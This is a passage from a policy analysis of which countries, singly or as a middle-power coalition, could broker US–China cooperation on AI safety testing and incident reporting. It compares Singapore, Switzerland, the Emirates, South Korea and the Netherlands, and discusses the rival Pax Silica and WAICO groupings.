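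Private models would be harder to test because Britain would need cooperation from both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to accept that a summary of their results might go to Beijing, and the US government could forbid sharing it. Chinese companies that keep models private would have to give British testers access to them. A fair exchange might be one American model for one Chinese model, each tested on sealed equipment. American officials may see little reason to agree while the best Chinese models are free to download.

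Even where Britain is a poor choice of broker, it could persuade the United States to make the job easier for another country. Macmillan did more for the test ban by pressing Kennedy than by proposing terms to Khrushchev. Burnham could press Trump to publish what the American government treats as a reportable incident, or to let a less closely allied country see the results of American tests. Jones suggested something similar in September, when he urged Britain to sign the Finnish proposal and then broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it. Britain would give up some of its claim to be neutral, though Beijing has probably never believed that claim.

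## Which other countries could do it, alone or together?

Singapore looks like the best alternative to Britain for technical work, such as comparing model tests, and Switzerland looks best for carrying messages between Washington and Beijing. A group of middle powers might push the two governments to talk, but one of its members acting alone would probably mediate better.

### Two camps

Two new organisations have made it harder for any country to be neutral on AI. One is Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs. It began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Its founding declaration is non-binding (Ng, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, 2025). But Jacob Helberg, the State Department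 official who launched Pax Silica, presents it as part of winning the AI race. In remarks that the Hudson Institute published, he said that American-led systems must become "the global default".

China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. WAICO's main work is training and technology for developing countries.

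Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands had all signed the Pax Silica declaration by June, according to the list in Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*. None of them was among WAICO's first 37 members. Switzerland was on neither list, and Kazakhstan was the only country on both.

Washington may not tolerate double membership for long. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI. The draft objects to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, summarised it as a warning against joining China's rival framework, but Brookings points out that it never names China. The wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would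 send the letter.

Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that countries will manage their various dependencies instead of choosing a side. The membership lists partly support this, since more than 100 countries had joined neither organisation by the summer, even counting every EU state as part of Pax Silica. But few of those countries have a team that can test frontier models, so most of the technically capable candidates are already in the American camp.

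A Chinese official can discuss the meaning of "incident" with a Pax Silica member without revealing much, but handing over records of an attack is more sensitive. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that in November ten countries, including Singapore, South Korea, the Emirates and Britain, endorsed a further declaration that proposes five working groups, one of them on technology security. Beijing might reasonably withhold an incident file if the Singaporeans receiving it also sat in that group with Americans.

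A would-be broker could ask for observer or guest status in both organisations instead of full membership. WAICO's council can admit any non-member state as an observer, and Pax Silica has given Canada guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Such status would give the broker contacts on both sides, if Washington allowed it.

### Singapore's technical work

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Some worked for the leading American AI companies. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. It also identifies research that rivals could share without giving either an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

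The researchers agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on what to stop. They also could not commit their governments. But Singapore included Chinese scientists in the technical discussion, whereas Britain left China out of the testing talks at Bletchley.

Singapore also has an AI safety institute, which has led joint tests with institutes in other countries. It has far fewer staff than AISI, and China does not belong to the network that runs those tests. But Singapore could invite a Chinese institute to repeat a test on an open-weight model, as Britain could with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. English and Mandarin are both official languages in Singapore, so it should be easier to find engineers and lawyers there who can write the same definition in both.

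Singapore has a long record as a host. Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, there in 2018, and defence ministers gather there every year. At the 2023 gathering, China's defence minister shook hands with his American counterpart but refused to hold a meeting. In 2024, a new Chinese minister agreed to one. The venue was the same in both years, so the improvement probably came from better relations between the two countries.

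Singapore buys American fighter aircraft and lets US Navy ships use its bases, so it is not militarily neutral. But China would have less to fear from it on intelligence, because Singapore is outside the intelligence alliance that makes Britain so hard for Beijing to trust. Fortune (2025) cites a Singapore-based academic who counts "intelligence alignment" among Britain's contributions to Pax Silica.

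### Messages and meetings in Geneva

Switzerland has experience relaying warnings, the job for which Britain is least suitable. It has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. In January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington sent the Swiss embassy in Tehran an encrypted fax urging Iran not to escalate, and the Swiss ambassador delivered the message by hand.

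Unlike the United States and Iran, the United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so a Swiss route would be a backup for times when Beijing refuses to answer the direct line. Washington could encrypt a warning so that only the Chinese duty officer could read it, and the Swiss would simply deliver it and record the time. They could not leak or misquote the message and would not need AI experts on duty. However, a Chinese officer who needed permission to answer Washington might also need it to answer the Swiss.

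Technical work would be harder for Switzerland. Its universities have trained an open language model, but its government has no testing team comparable to AISI.

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit comes five months before the G20 meets in Manchester. The Swiss government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. Switzerland is also planning preparatory events open to governments and researchers, and one of these could test draft definitions of an AI incident before Burnham presents his compact.

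In February, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Trump opposes such rules. The official description from August instead says the summit will bridge "innovation and trust", which Washington may find easier to accept. Parmelin also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers do not control AI governance. That demand is fair, but odd for a government that might want to broker between those powers.

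Geneva also hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on July 6 and 7, 2026. The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that it cannot bind the United States or China and would mainly help other countries make their rules compatible.

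Some of that work could still help the United States and China. Costa Rica suggested that by 2027 countries should have shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. If investigators in Virginia and Ningbo recorded the same facts in the same format, they could compare attacks much faster. Washington and Beijing could copy the format without joining anything. American officials might reject it if it came from the UN, but Costa Rica has also signed the Pax Silica declaration and could present it to them as a partner's idea.

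### The Emirates, South Korea and the Netherlands

The Emirates have been a convenient place for private experts to meet. In November 2025, more than 30 Americans and Chinese met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Emirates will also host the global AI summit in 2028, as Swissinfo reported. They have brokered many prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine.

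The Emirates' weakness as a mediator is that they depend on American chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists aligning with an AI superpower as one of four strategies for middle powers, and the Emirates have largely chosen it. They are building a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi that needs chips only Washington can license. G42, the main Emirati AI company, gave up its Chinese investments under American pressure. Beijing knows that an Emirati mediator who annoyed Washington could put the data centre at risk.

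South Korea and the Netherlands have led international consultations on military AI, which have produced declarations supporting human control, as GCSP notes. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the third, in Spain in February 2026. The consultations could still supply wording for the human-control understanding that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, but South Korea and the Netherlands evidently cannot make the two powers sign.

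Both countries also have close security ties to Washington. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, though Trump and Xi chose to meet there in October 2025. The Dutch government has never let ASML, which makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, ship its best ones to China. In 2025 it also took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, and Beijing retaliated by blocking some of Nexperia's exports. Dutch engineers could advise on tracking chips, but China would probably refuse to let them inspect its data centres.

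The ratings below are judgements based on this record.

| Country | Access to both capitals | Technical skill | Independence | Most relevant experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Good | Good | Fair | Singapore Consensus, joint model tests |
| Switzerland | Good | Fair | Good | 2024 official talks, American messages to Iran |
| Emirates | Good | Fair | Poor | 2025 unofficial talks, prisoner exchanges |
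| South Korea | Fair | Good | Poor | Military AI consultations |
| Netherlands | Fair | Good | Poor | Military AI consultations |

Demand for a third country to host talks is currently weak. In 2026, the US and Chinese governments have held their announced discussions of AI in each other's countries. Neutral venues seem more useful to private experts, who have no summits of their own around which to arrange meetings.

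### The case for a group

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for a middle-power coalition at Davos in January 2026. He urged middle powers to act together because countries not at the table are "on the menu".

The Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar argument about safety in June. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports his warning that others could use AI unsafely, maliciously or "simply to dominate us economically". Other speakers at the same Ottawa event wanted a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause now, and concluded that middle powers needed a coalition to be heard.

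A coalition would have bargaining power. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, materials and fast memory that American AI depends on. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends looking for such chokepoints, parts of the supply chain that are hard to replace. Chokepoints would be most valuable if AI advanced quickly and the best models stayed far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the means and the motive to restrict access to those models.

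Mediation would also be more necessary and more difficult in that situation, because the dangers would be growing fast and the middle powers would depend heavily on Washington for access to models. If progress was fast but open-weight models kept up, Singapore or South Korea could test the most dangerous models without anyone's permission.

So far, governments have done little to build the coalition. An adviser at the Ottawa event said Carney's speech had led to little meaningful follow-up, and that same week Carney reportedly backed an American-led coalition. In October, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) described a proposal from Canadian foreign-policy experts for Canada and the EU to draft a "Middle Power Charter".

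Sceptics doubt that the middle powers should compete for influence over frontier AI at all. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that they can instead compete, and even lead, in adapting the technology to their own governments and economies. Spending figures support the sceptics' doubt. Brookings reports that five American companies may invest more than $700 billion this year, while the EU's plan for up to seven large AI computing centres offers at most €10 billion of public money. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent.

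But a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American models has more to lose by upsetting Washington. Winter-Levy notes that Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos in June, less than two weeks after Anthropic had widened it. Following Leicht and Ball's advice might make a country richer but less independent as a mediator, unless it kept open-weight models ready as a replacement.

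### Can a group with leverage mediate?

Research on past crises finds that a mediator's rewards and threats help produce formal agreements, but a middle-power coalition would find it hard to reward both sides. It could not promise China the best chipmaking machines without a Dutch licence, and American export rules cover some equipment that other countries make with American technology. The coalition could threaten to withhold parts from American companies, but Washington could respond by restricting the chips that the coalition's own members need. Japan's main industrial AI project, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings advises against using these supplies as leverage.

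The coalition would also have trouble convincing American officials that its assurances about Beijing were true, because its members would benefit from a slowdown by both powers, which would let them fall behind less quickly. Kydd's model of neutral peacemakers predicts this distrust. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, wants middle powers to lead on safety but says their alliances and mistrust of Beijing mean they must work with Silicon Valley first. That may be the quickest way to get access to American models, but it would confirm Chinese suspicions about the coalition.

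Groups are slow too. If each of ten members independently had a 90% chance of approving a request, all ten would approve it only 35% of the time. The EU joined Pax Silica only after overcoming initial French opposition. The eight countries in the test-ban talks could agree on their memorandum only by keeping it vague, while Sweden's separate work on earthquake monitoring was much clearer.

A coalition could therefore press both powers to talk and leave the mediation to a country that was not leading the campaign. It could also offer a wider choice of engineers to investigate incidents or inspect data centres. If five countries each nominated six, Washington and Beijing could each reject ten without giving a reason, and at least ten would remain. Neither government would have to trust a whole country, although both would still need to agree on what the engineers could see.
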